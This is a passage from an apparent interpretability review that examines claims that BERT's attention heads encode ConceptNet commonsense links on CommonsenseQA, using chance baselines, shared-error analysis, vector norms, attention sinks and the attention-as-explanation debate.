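A researcher who tests 144 heads and reports the best one needs to check how well the best would score by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous example of what happens without such a check. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT whose weights are random. Some of the many features in its internal vectors correlated significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether a film review was positive.

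For the whole set of questions, luck of this kind is a minor matter. A head that hits 10.53% of the time, tested on 1,147 questions, has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1053 \times 0.8947}{1147}} \approx 0.0091$$

or 0.91 percentage points. The highest of 144 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.6 standard errors above the mean. If every head picked question words at random, the best would therefore be expected to score

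$$10.53 + 2.6 \times 0.91 \approx 12.9\%$$

BERT's heads are not independent, but their similarity reduces the effective number of tries, which would lower this figure. The best observed score, 46.82%, is about 40 standard errors above chance, so picking the best of many heads can't explain it.

Cui and colleagues also looked for the best head for each ConceptNet relation in the fine-tuned model, and concluded that certain heads capture specific relations. The shares in this table are for the full CommonsenseQA dataset and come from Talmor and colleagues, who list only the ten most common relations. The last three relations in the table are not on that list, so each must make up 1.2% of the questions or less.

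| Relation | Share of questions (%) | Best head | Its accuracy (%) | Average over heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtLocation | 47.3 | 8-7 | 55.85 | 18.42 |
| Causes | 17.3 | 8-7 | 55.93 | 18.91 |
| CapableOf | 9.4 | 8-1 | 47.88 | 14.71 |
| Antonym | 8.5 | 4-3 | 52.53 | 10.97 |
| HasSubevent | 3.6 | 9-0 | 55.29 | 18.74 |
| HasPrerequisite | 3.3 | 9-8 | 54.15 | 18.93 |
| CausesDesire | 2.1 | 4-0 | 48.89 | 14.28 |
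| Desires | 1.7 | 8-1 | 40.00 | 7.92 |
| PartOf | 1.6 | 9-0 | 59.09 | 18.56 |
| HasProperty | 1.2 | 9-1 | 54.00 | 15.12 |
| MotivatedByGoal | – | 9-7 | 75.56 | 24.31 |
| HasA | – | 8-1 | 68.89 | 22.10 |
| RelatedTo | – | 9-0 | 62.22 | 18.44 |

The three highest scores belong to the three rarest relations, which is what selection tends to produce when there are few questions. HasA has nine. The probability that a head picking words at random gets at least four of them right is

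$$\sum_{k=4}^{9} \binom{9}{k} 0.1053^k \times 0.8947^{9-k} \approx 0.010$$

With 144 heads, one or two would be expected to do this by luck, and each would show an accuracy of 44% or more.

The actual 68.89% is higher than that. It corresponds to 31 hits out of 45, again five cases per question, or roughly six questions out of nine, and uniform guessing would almost never produce it even with 144 tries. But uniform guessing is the wrong comparison for a claim about specialised heads. At least three heads of the fine-tuned model have an accuracy above 45% on the questions as a whole. A head that finds the question concept 49% of the time, whatever the relation, gets six or more out of nine right with a probability of about 23%. With several such heads to choose from, a score like the one for HasA is unremarkable and needs no head devoted to HasA. (Counting 45 cases in place of nine questions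 doesn't add much, because the five cases for a question share all of its words.)

The two relations with plenty of questions, AtLocation and Causes, suggest that heads don't specialise by relation. Both have the same best head, 8-7, with accuracies that differ by less than a tenth of a point. Places and causes are different enough that a head specialised for one should do worse on the other. Head 8-7 does seem to do worse on the remaining questions. If the relations are as common among the 1,147 questions as in the full dataset, it must average about 37% on the rest to reach 49.22% overall. That gap could come from the relations or from the kinds of words that serve as question concepts. The concept in an Antonym question is often an adjective, and the example that Talmor and colleagues give for Desires is about what "all humans" want. A head that attended to distinctive nouns would do badly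 on both relations, and they do have the lowest averages in the table. The relation labels are also only a rough guide to what the questions are about.

### Why uniform chance is a low bar

Correcting for the number of heads deals with only one kind of false discovery. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with what the same method finds in a randomised network. The 10.53% baseline is the simplest form of chance. It assumes that every token of the question is equally likely to attract attention, so in the river question "on", "a" and "to" are as likely to attract it as "river".

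A head that simply prefers nouns would beat uniform chance on the river question. The question has 17 words, so uniform chance gives "river" a probability of about 6%. Four of the words are nouns (river, cup, water and day), so a head that picked a noun at random would be right 25% of the time. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found such a preference in a related model, the small version of GPT-2. Nouns received 43% of the attention in one head, against a mean of 21% over all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech they tested, some head gave that part more than twice its average share. The evidence for BERT is thinner. *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* (2021) identifies two heads of pre-trained BERT in which function words and punctuation have clearly different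 attention distributions from other tokens.

Whether a preference for nouns could explain the score of 46.82% depends on how many nouns the questions contain. If every question had four, the best of 144 heads choosing among the nouns at random would be expected to score only about 28%. But many questions have fewer. "Where would I not want a fox?", another CommonsenseQA question, has one noun, so a head that always chose a noun would get it right, while uniform chance is one in seven. To reach 46.82%, a head would have to narrow the choice to about two words in a typical question. We can't tell whether part of speech alone does that without counting the nouns in the 1,147 questions, which would be a quick check.

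Rarity is another property of single words that could help a head find the right question word. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied transformers trained to translate from English into Russian, German and French. In every model, they found a head in the first layer that points to the rarest words of the sentence. In the model trained on film subtitles, this head gave its highest weight to the rarest token in 66% of cases and to one of the two rarest in 83%, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words. Such a head could do well on CommonsenseQA without any link between answer and question, because the workers built each question around its concept and filled in the rest with ordinary words. It would fail on the river question, where "upright" is probably rarer than "river", but could easily succeed with "fox". Voita and colleagues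 did not study BERT, so this is only a candidate explanation.

### The first layer does almost as well as any other

The layer averages give these word-level explanations some support. In pre-trained BERT, the first layer has the highest average, 22.95%, and its best head reaches 46.16%. The best head in the whole network scores 46.82%, a difference of 0.66 points, which is well within the standard error. On this measure, nine more layers of processing do not detectably improve the best score.

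That matters because each token's vector, when it reaches a first-layer head, combines only the token itself, its position and its segment. The vector for "river" contains nothing yet about cups, sunshine or catching water. The match between "waterfall" and "river" would be the same if the question asked where on a river nobody could ever catch water, provided both words stayed in the same positions.

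A first-layer head can still prefer "river" for two different reasons. Write $q_a$ for the query of answer $a$, $k_w$ for the key of question word $w$, and $\bar{q}$ for the average query over many possible answers. The match between the two words then splits into two parts:

$$q_a \cdot k_w = \bar{q} \cdot k_w + (q_a - \bar{q}) \cdot k_w$$

The first part is the same for every answer, and is high for question words that always attract the head's attention, for example because they are nouns or rare. The second part depends on the pair of answer and question word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first part is 3 for "river" and at most 1 for any other question word, while the second part stays between -0.5 and 0.5. The head will then attend most to "river" whether the answer is "waterfall", "pebble", "mountain" or anything else, and each case will count as a hit. If the first part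 is about equal for all words, only the second can produce hits, and they would reflect some association between "waterfall" and "river" that BERT learned from text.

Such an association would reflect some knowledge, since a model never trained on text about waterfalls could not have it, and a person who connects the two words may be relying on little more. But it would contain less than the ConceptNet triple, which also includes the fact that one is located at the other. Fine-tuning hardly changed the first layer's average, which went from 22.95% to 23.05%, so whichever part is responsible was there before BERT was trained on any CommonsenseQA questions.

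The later layers could be reaching a similar score in a more elaborate way. Heads 9-0 and 8-7 receive vectors that already contain much information from the rest of the sentence, and the accuracies don't rule out that these heads respond to a relation between the two concepts. The accuracies do show that some heads pick out the question concept more than four times as often as uniform chance, and that this is not due to luck in choosing the heads. The reason remains open because the most associated word test compares words within one question and never compares one answer with another. A head that picked out "river" as the topic of the question, regardless of the answer, would get a perfect score.

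## Testing whether link strength matches the answer BERT chooses

Cui and colleagues ran a second test to see whether the links are related to BERT's answers. They kept the question concept fixed and compared how strongly each candidate answer is linked to it. If "waterfall" has a stronger link to "river" than the other candidates do, and BERT chooses "waterfall", the link and the choice agree. They argued that frequent agreement would be evidence that BERT uses commonsense knowledge.

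### Comparing the five candidates

In each of the five sequences that BERT reads for a question, the link weight is the average attention weight from the answer's tokens to the question concept's tokens. With $T$ for the answer's tokens and $C$ for those of the question concept,

$$\bar{\alpha}_{a \to q} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|C|} \sum_{j \in T} \sum_{i \in C} \alpha_{ji}$$

The candidate with the highest link weight is the head's most associated target. The overlap rate is the share of the $D$ questions on which this is also the model's choice:

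$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{target}_d = \text{choice}_d\right]$$

A head's agreement with the model is how often the candidate it picks is the model's choice, and its accuracy is how often that candidate is the right answer. A head that picked candidates at random would score 20% on both measures, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points over 1,147 questions.

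Here is how one head might do on the river question, with invented numbers.

| Candidate | Link weight to "river" | Link weight to [CLS] | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterfall (right answer) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| bridge | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| valley | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| pebble | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| mountain | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The head's most associated target is "bridge", which is also the model's choice. The question counts towards the overlap rate even though "bridge" is the wrong answer.

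The [CLS] column shows the comparison measure, the most associated sentence. It works the same way but uses the link from the answer concept to [CLS], and here it picks "pebble". Cui and colleagues chose [CLS] because the output layer takes its vector as input, so one might expect links to [CLS] to match BERT's choice better than links to the question concept do.

The five link weights are hard to compare because they come from sequences of different lengths. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. With a one-token answer, the river sequence has about 22 tokens, so "river" receives 1/22 of the attention, or 0.045. With a two-token answer, it receives 1/23, or 0.043. The head's most associated target is therefore always one of the shortest candidates, even though the head contains no information about rivers. If a model favoured short answers, this target would match the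 model's answer more than 20% of the time. According to Talmor and colleagues, 44% of the answers in the dataset have more than one token.

### Overlap in the final layer

The main results are for the twelve heads of the final layer.

| Model | Link from answer to | Average overlap (%) | Lowest head (%) | Highest head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | question concept | 45.87 | 32.00 | 54.14 |
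| Fine-tuned | [CLS] | 18.85 | 8.89 | 56.23 |
| Frozen | question concept | 28.42 | 16.04 | 36.88 |
| Frozen | [CLS] | 10.76 | 3.31 | 43.85 |

In the fine-tuned model, every head's link to the question concept matches the model's choice far more often than chance. Cui and colleagues trained the model five times, and the match rate averaged 44.1% over the twelve heads and all five runs, so the result does not come from a single lucky run.

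They took the lower figures for [CLS] to mean that the model's prediction is more closely related to the link to the question concept than to the link to [CLS]. The averages support this, but they obscure a strong relation between the [CLS] link and the choice in one head of the frozen model. In that head, the candidate with the strongest link to [CLS] is the model's choice only 3.31% of the time, about 14 standard errors below the roughly 20% expected by chance. The link to [CLS] there is negatively correlated with the choice, as it tends to be weaker for the chosen candidate.

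Head 11-2 shows the opposite pattern, with the lowest overlap for the question concept and the highest for [CLS] in both models. In the fine-tuned model, its [CLS] overlap of 56.23% is higher than the overlap for any concept link, but only in the run that the paper reports in full. Over five runs, its [CLS] overlap averages 49.5%, while the highest average for concept links is 53.7%, from head 11-7.

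A token's attention weights sum to 1, so a plausible explanation is that the answer's attention shifts between the question and [CLS] depending on how well the answer fits. In most final-layer heads, an answer that fits well would attend more to the question and less to [CLS], and in head 11-2 it would do the reverse. Answer length is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because a longer answer would tend to weaken both links rather than strengthen one and weaken the other.

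If attention shifts towards the question as a whole, the question concept may have no special role. The test doesn't measure the links from "waterfall" to "cup" or "sunny", and those might match the model's choice just as often. The other words of the question would have been a better comparison for this purpose than [CLS].

### How often the heads pick the right answer

Cui and colleagues also grouped the questions by how many of the twelve final-layer heads gave the right answer the strongest association. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

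| Heads picking the right answer | Questions | Model's accuracy (%) | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158 | 20.89 | 33 |
| 1 | 135 | 28.15 | 38 |
| 2 | 119 | 52.10 | 62 |
| 3 | 132 | 53.79 | 71 |
| 4 | 93 | 62.37 | 58 |
| 5 | 106 | 66.04 | 70 |
| 6 | 88 | 68.18 | 60 |
| 7 | 69 | 78.26 | 54 |
| 8 | 63 | 82.54 | 52 |
| 9 | 57 | 92.98 | 53 |
| 10 | 47 | 89.36 | 42 |
| 11 | 44 | 97.73 | 43 |
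| 12 | 36 | 100.00 | 36 |

The fine-tuned model's accuracy rises from 20.89% when no head picks the right answer to 100% when all twelve do. Cui and colleagues interpret this as evidence that using structured commonsense knowledge leads to better predictions. But the same trend would appear if the heads copied the model's choice without influencing it. If all twelve always did so, accuracy would be 0% when no head was right and 100% when all twelve were.

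The twelve heads also tend to be right or wrong on the same questions, so they are far from twelve independent sources of evidence. If each head picked the right answer independently and at the same rate on every question, about five questions would have no head right, and almost certainly none would have all twelve right. In fact, 158 questions had no head right and 36 had all twelve right. This is partly because some questions are easier than others, but the heads may also be responding to the same signal.

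The table gives the heads' own accuracy, too. Multiplying each number of heads by its number of questions and adding up gives 5,085 right picks out of $12 \times 1147 = 13764$:

$$\frac{0 \cdot 158 + 1 \cdot 135 + 2 \cdot 119 + \dots + 12 \cdot 36}{13764} = \frac{5085}{13764} \approx 36.9\%$$

So a final-layer head picks the right answer 36.9% of the time on average, and the model's choice 45.9% of the time.

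The 36.9% should be compared with the accuracy a head could reach from the ConceptNet relation alone. The dataset was built so that at least four of the five candidates have the same relation to the question concept. A head that registered only that relation and picked evenly among those four would be right 25% of the time. It might do worse, because Talmor and colleagues encouraged workers to make the fifth candidate seem plausible or related to the question, so ConceptNet may also link some of those candidates to the question concept.

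If a head responded only to a candidate's relation to "river", its overlap rate would also be at most 25%. It would pick evenly among the four candidates that share that relation, matching the model's choice 25% of the time if the model never chose the unrelated fifth candidate, and less often if it sometimes did. The average overlap rates for both the fine-tuned and the frozen model exceed 25%, so the heads must respond to something that differs among those four candidates.

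Degree of association might distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, if "waterfall" is more closely tied to "river" than "pebble" is. Talmor and colleagues tested a simple method that picks the answer whose vector is most similar to the average vector of the question's words. It scored 29.1% with word vectors derived from ConceptNet and 22.3% with ordinary ones. When random concepts replaced the hard wrong answers, the score with ConceptNet vectors was 54.0%. General relatedness thus helps a good deal in rejecting random concepts but only a little in choosing among answers that are all related to the question.

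Final-layer heads have access to more than this, because the vectors for "waterfall" and "river" have already passed through eleven layers and can contain information about the cup and the sunny day. A stronger link may therefore mean that a waterfall fits the whole question. That would be relevant to common sense, and arguably more interesting than the fact that waterfalls are found on rivers. But link strength in the final layer is a poor measure of whether BERT encodes the ConceptNet triple.

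### Shared errors

The heads could match the model's choice simply because both tend to be right. How much agreement would this produce? Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give a formula for the agreement expected from two independent answerers of multiple-choice questions. For accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and five candidates, it is

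$$a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)}{4}$$

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong answer. With 36.9% for the heads and 58.6% for the model,

$$0.369 \times 0.586 + \frac{0.631 \times 0.414}{4} \approx 0.282$$

The observed overlap is 45.9%. The calculation assumes that the head is no more likely to be right on questions that the model gets right, and that errors fall evenly on the four wrong answers. Neither assumption is realistic, but the head-count table makes it possible to drop the first. Multiplying each number of heads by the number of questions that the model got right gives 3,913 cases in which the head and the model are both right, or 28.4% of the total, where independence would give 21.6%. Both are wrong in 32.9% of cases. If the errors still fell evenly, the overlap would be

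$$28.4 + \frac{32.9}{4} \approx 36.7\%$$

which is still nine points too low. The heads and the model must therefore share wrong answers. Of the 45.9 points of overlap, 28.4 are shared right answers and the other 17.4 are shared errors.

When two systems are both accurate, they agree mostly on right answers, so their errors reveal more about whether they work in the same way. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) made this point about comparing people with image-recognition networks. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) proposes a measure that uses only cases where both systems are wrong. When BERT's final-layer heads and its output are both wrong, they agree 53% of the time, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers.

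The same totals show how often a head picks a particular candidate, depending on whether that candidate is correct and whether the model chose it.

| | Model chose it (%) | Model did not choose it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 48.5 | 20.6 |
| A given wrong answer | 42.1 | 12.7 |

Whether the model chose an answer makes a difference of 28 or 29 points, compared with only six to eight for whether the answer is correct. When the model is wrong, the heads pick its wrong answer twice as often as the right one. They still pick the right answer more often than the other rejected candidates, perhaps because it is often the model's second choice. The differences are approximate because these comparisons mix easy and hard questions, but the final-layer links clearly match BERT's answers more closely than the correct ones.

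This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' conclusion. If BERT relies on links to the question concept, and the wrong answer "bridge" has a stronger link to "river" than the correct answer "waterfall" does, BERT will choose "bridge", and the head and the model will make the same error. A model that used unreliable links would make many such errors.

Training on CommonsenseQA could itself teach BERT misleading links. In the main version of the dataset, which Cui and colleagues appear to have used, questions about the same concept can occur in both the training set and the test set with different answers. A model trained on the question whose answer is "bridge" may learn to connect "bridge" with "river" and then choose "bridge" when the answer should be "waterfall". Talmor and colleagues suspected that memorising such pairs hurts trained models. Their BERT-large scored 55.9% on this version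 and 63.6% on one whose training and test sets shared no question concepts. If memorised links cause the shared errors, the wrong candidates that models choose should disproportionately be ones that were right answers in training. Researchers could check this without new experiments.

Alternatively, the final-layer links may reflect something that earlier layers have already computed. BERT never compares the candidates directly, but its vectors for "bridge" may indicate how well a bridge fits the question before the final layer. If answers that fit well attend more to the question, the link will match BERT's choice, right or wrong, without having caused it. This explanation suits the final layer better because a link there cannot affect the score.

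Both might also depend on a third factor, such as how often the two concepts occur together in text. Separate language models share many errors even without access to each other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzed 2,485 pairs of models and reports that, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer at a baseline rate of about 60%. The questions and models differ, so this figure is not directly comparable with BERT's 53%, but it shows that a high rate of shared errors need not mean that one answerer influences the other.

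In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) ran a later, more informative version of the test on 24 newer models that read all the options in one prompt. For each head, they took the dot product between the query of the prompt's last token and the key of the token that ends each option, and counted the option with the highest value as the head's pick. They used 5% of the questions to choose the best head and tested it on the rest. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test about how a short text continues, the best head of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was right 64.0% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 39.2% of the time.

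Some heads are much more accurate than the model, so they can't merely reflect its final answer. Part of this gap arises because the models struggle with the answer format, and adding examples to the prompt narrows the gap. When Tulchinskii and colleagues removed these heads from Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy fell almost to chance. But they warn that some heads attend clearly to the options and still aren't good at selecting the right one. BERT's final-layer heads don't offer comparable evidence, since on average they are much less accurate than the model.

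### Evidence from the frozen model

The frozen model gives more support to Cui and colleagues' interpretation. Ten of its twelve final-layer heads have an overlap rate of at least 24.5%, nearly four standard errors above chance, and the best reaches 36.88%. Because freezing leaves the heads unchanged, the attention patterns behind these figures come from BERT's original training. They contain information related to what the output layer can extract from [CLS].

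The frozen heads seem to share errors with their model as well. No head-count table is available for this model, but the formula for independent answerers can be solved for the heads' accuracy. For an overlap of 28.42% with a model that is right 39.23% of the time, it gives

$$a = \frac{0.2842 - 0.6077/4}{0.3923 - 0.6077/4} \approx 0.55$$

For right answers alone to explain this much agreement with the model, the heads would need to be right 55% of the time, far more often than the model itself. Allowing for the same questions being hard for both would lower this figure, but some of the frozen model's overlap with the heads probably also consists of shared errors. Whatever the heads and the output layer have in common was in BERT before it was given any of the questions, but it may be general associations between words rather than a set of facts.

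Fine-tuning then raised the final layer's average by 17 points. Cui and colleagues stress that the training does not directly reward a stronger link between the two concepts. They concluded that the model learns to use commonsense information. If so, one might also expect higher overlap in the earlier layers, whose links can influence the score.

### Overlap before the final layer

In most layers of the complete fine-tuned model, the strength of a typical head's link has almost no relation to the answer BERT chooses. Averaging the published figures for individual heads over five runs gives about 20% for most layers, with a slight rise near the top and a jump in the final layer. A low average does not rule out a few influential heads, and some in the eleventh layer reach about 35%.

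Cui and colleagues also built truncated models by attaching the output layer to an earlier layer and leaving out everything above it. They trained a fine-tuned and a frozen version of each, and measured the overlap in the layer attached to the output layer.

| Last layer | Overlap of this layer in the complete fine-tuned model (%) | Overlap when it is last, fine-tuned (%) | Overlap when it is last, frozen (%) | Accuracy, fine-tuned (%) | Accuracy, frozen (%) |
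|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 22 | 34.1 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 33.8 |
| Fifth | 20 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 45.0 | 32.4 |
| Sixth | 20 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| Seventh | 21 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 48.7 | 33.0 |
| Eighth | 20 | 21.4 | 21.5 | 49.4 | 33.6 |
| Ninth | 20 | 24.0 | 24.8 | 51.5 | 32.5 |
| Tenth | 22 | 27.9 | 28.5 | 53.4 | 33.7 |
| Eleventh | 25 | 26.7 | 27.1 | 56.5 | 35.5 |
| Twelfth | 44 | 45.9 | 28.4 | 58.6 | 39.2 |

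The fourth layer's overlap is about 22% in the complete model but 34% when the network ends there. The words and the starting parameters are the same in both cases. If overlap measured a fixed store of commonsense links in the fourth layer, moving the output layer should not change it this much. The difference suggests that overlap depends partly on how close the heads are to the point where the model produces its score, as one would expect if attention reflected a judgment as it formed. (The truncated model also makes different choices, so the change need not lie entirely in the attention weights.)

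Being last does not always have this effect. Overlap rises only from about 25% to 27% for the eleventh layer and barely changes for the eighth. An explanation based on position alone would have to account for why overlap is high when the network ends at the fourth or twelfth layer but not at most of the layers between them.

The same table weakens the claim that fine-tuning improves answers by strengthening these links. Cui and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised both accuracy and overlap more in the higher layers, but among those layers overlap fits that pattern only in the twelfth. From the fifth layer to the eleventh, the fine-tuned and frozen versions differ in overlap by one point or less. When the network ends at the eleventh layer, fine-tuning raises accuracy from 35.5% to 56.5%, while overlap, the match between the model's choices and the links in its last layer, falls from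 27.1% to 26.7%. Adding the twelfth layer raises overlap by 19 points but accuracy by only two. Cui and colleagues concluded from this that the knowledge they measured accounts for only part of what BERT uses on the task.

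## What an attention weight leaves out

Both of Cui and colleagues' tests treat a larger attention weight as a stronger link. But the weight is only one factor in how much a word changes BERT's representation of another word, and that change may not affect the answer. Much of the research on the steps between weight and answer came out of a dispute over whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions at all.

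### Long and short vectors

Since a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, even a weight close to 1 contributes little if the value vector is very short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the current vector of token $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is this head's part of the matrix that the layer applies to the joined outputs of its heads. They proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of its term in the sum:

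$$\|\alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\, \|f(x_j)\|$$

In the earlier river example, the answer "waterfall" had a link weight of 0.12 to "river" and 0.11 to "water". With invented transformed values, the ranking can reverse:

| Token | Link weight | Transformed value | Its length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.12 | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.48 |
| water | 0.11 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.55 |

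The head scores a hit when words are ranked by attention weight, because "river" comes first, but a miss when they are ranked by the norm measure, which puts "water" first.

Differences in length of this size are common. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the standard deviation was on average 22% of the mean, and in one head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. A word with slightly more weight than any other may therefore not rank first once length is counted, though a word with three times the weight of the next usually will.

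Common words tend to have short transformed vectors (the rank correlation between rarity and length was 0.75), although they do not get systematically lower weights. The norm measure would therefore rank words like "on" and "to" lower, and might show that heads draw on the question concept more often than it appears from the weights. But it would also rank rare words higher, so "upright" might come above "river", and a researcher would need to check again whether rarity explains the hits.

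There is some evidence that the norm measure finds better links. Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation system to match each English word to a German one. In the best layer, the error rate against human annotations was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with the norm measure.

Correcting for vector length affects the overlap rate more in later layers. In the first layer, "river" has the same vector whichever candidate follows the question, so multiplying by its length can't change which candidate has the strongest link to it. In the final layer, where the overlap is highest, the vector for "river" differs between candidates. Its length may differ too, so the correction could change which candidate has the strongest link.

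### Attention to [SEP] and other resting places

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even if no word in the sentence is relevant to what the head does. The head can still keep its output small by putting most of its weight on a token with a short transformed vector. For example, if it gives 0.9 of its weight to a vector of length 0.4 and 0.1 to vectors of length 4, its output has a length of at most 0.76. If all its weight went to the longer vectors, the length could reach 4.

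Clark and colleagues suspected that BERT uses [SEP] this way. They found that, from the fifth layer on, small changes in the attention to [SEP] hardly affected BERT's predictions of missing words. They also considered whether [SEP] might collect information about the whole passage for other tokens to use, but this is unlikely because [SEP] gives over 90% of its own attention to itself and the other [SEP]. Kobayashi and colleagues helped explain why attention to [SEP] has so little effect by showing that the more weight [SEP] receives, the shorter its transformed vector tends to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

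Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for a task in which a head should act only when a certain trigger appears. Attention that can give every token zero weight can do the same task without a sink.

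A head that attends to a sink may do more than stay inactive. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that sink vectors in newer models are short but point slightly away from those of other tokens, so attending to a sink subtracts a little of what the head would otherwise add. *Contribution Weights* (2026) also reports that sinks in a Llama model oppose the other tokens. It is unclear how far this applies to [SEP] in BERT, because *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that different architectures produce sinks in different ways.

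Sinks make candidates harder to compare. If "waterfall" has a link weight of 0.12 to "river" and "pebble" has 0.05, the head may be putting more attention on a sink for "pebble", which leaves less for every word of the question. If [CLS] is a sink in the final layer, this could also explain the shift of attention between the question and [CLS] described earlier. To distinguish greater attention to a sink from a weaker link to "river" itself, a researcher could divide the weight on "river" by the total weight on the question.

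### The path around attention

A layer adds the heads' output to the token's previous vector, so much of that vector passes through unchanged. This route is called the residual path. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split each token's new vector into a part from the other tokens and a part from the token itself, and compared their lengths:

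$$r = \frac{\|\text{part from other tokens}\|}{\|\text{part from other tokens}\| + \|\text{part from the token itself}\|}$$

They calculated this ratio for BERT-base, including more of the layer's steps each time. The last row adds layer normalization, which rescales the vector after the addition.

| What the calculation includes | Average share from other tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 |
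| Weights and transformed values | 85.2 |
| The residual path as well | 22.3 |
| Layer normalization as well | 18.8 |

A token's new vector appears to come almost entirely from other tokens if only the attention weights are counted. When the whole attention step is included, the other tokens contribute less than a fifth, and that share is their combined contribution across twelve heads. A link weight of 0.12 in one head will therefore usually change the answer's vector only slightly. Such changes can still matter, because they add up over layers and because a small change in the right direction can affect the output.

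### What a position holds after several layers

As these changes add up, the vector at the position of "river" comes to hold information about other words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how sensitive each vector in BERT-base is to small changes in each input token. After the first layer, the token at a vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector's total sensitivity. That share fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last.

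These shares are lower than the 2021 results might suggest, partly because the methods differ. Brunner and colleagues add up the separate effects of all the other tokens, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues add the tokens' vectors, which partly cancel out, and then measure the length of the sum. Brunner and colleagues also used sentences averaging 58 tokens, which is longer than a typical CommonsenseQA question with its answer, so the mixing may be weaker in CommonsenseQA.

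A high weight from "waterfall" to the "river" position in the tenth layer could thus be due to information about the cup or the sunny day that has accumulated there. Conversely, if the position of "on" has accumulated information about the river, "waterfall" can get that information by attending to "on", and the most associated word test will count a miss. Brunner and colleagues name Klein and Nabi's maximum attention score among the methods that assume a position still represents its original word.

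The assumption that a position still represents its original token has some support. A trained linear transformation could recover the original token from its final-layer vector 93% of the time. In the last two layers, a token was still the largest single contributor to its own vector in about 70% of cases. So it is still reasonable to label the position "river", as long as a link to it is not taken to be a link to that word alone.

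Brunner and colleagues also proved that, for inputs longer than about 64 tokens, infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same output from a BERT head. The threshold is about 64 because a value vector has 64 entries. This objection hardly affects Cui and colleagues' results, because a sequence like the one about the river has only about 22 tokens.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

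Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied models with a much simpler structure than BERT. In these models, a recurrent network processes the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, a single attention layer averages the vectors, and an output layer makes the prediction from that average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

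Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.44. It rose to about 0.67 when the model processed each word separately before the attention layer, which suggests that mixing information between words was part of the problem. In one negative review, the largest weight was on "waste", but the prediction stayed the same when Jain and Wallace constructed other weights that were largest on "was". In some cases changing the weights did change the prediction, as when a model found signs of diabetes in a patient's notes.

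Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights from text classifiers and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. In their main models, they compared removing the highest weight with removing a random one. In 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the model's decision. When only one did, it was usually the removal of the highest weight. They then removed weights one after another until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, starting with the weights that had the largest gradients more often took fewer removals than starting with the largest weights.

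Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Using the same kind of recurrent model, they first checked whether it needed attention at all. On two news datasets, equal weights for all words did almost as well as learned ones, so these datasets could not be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions.

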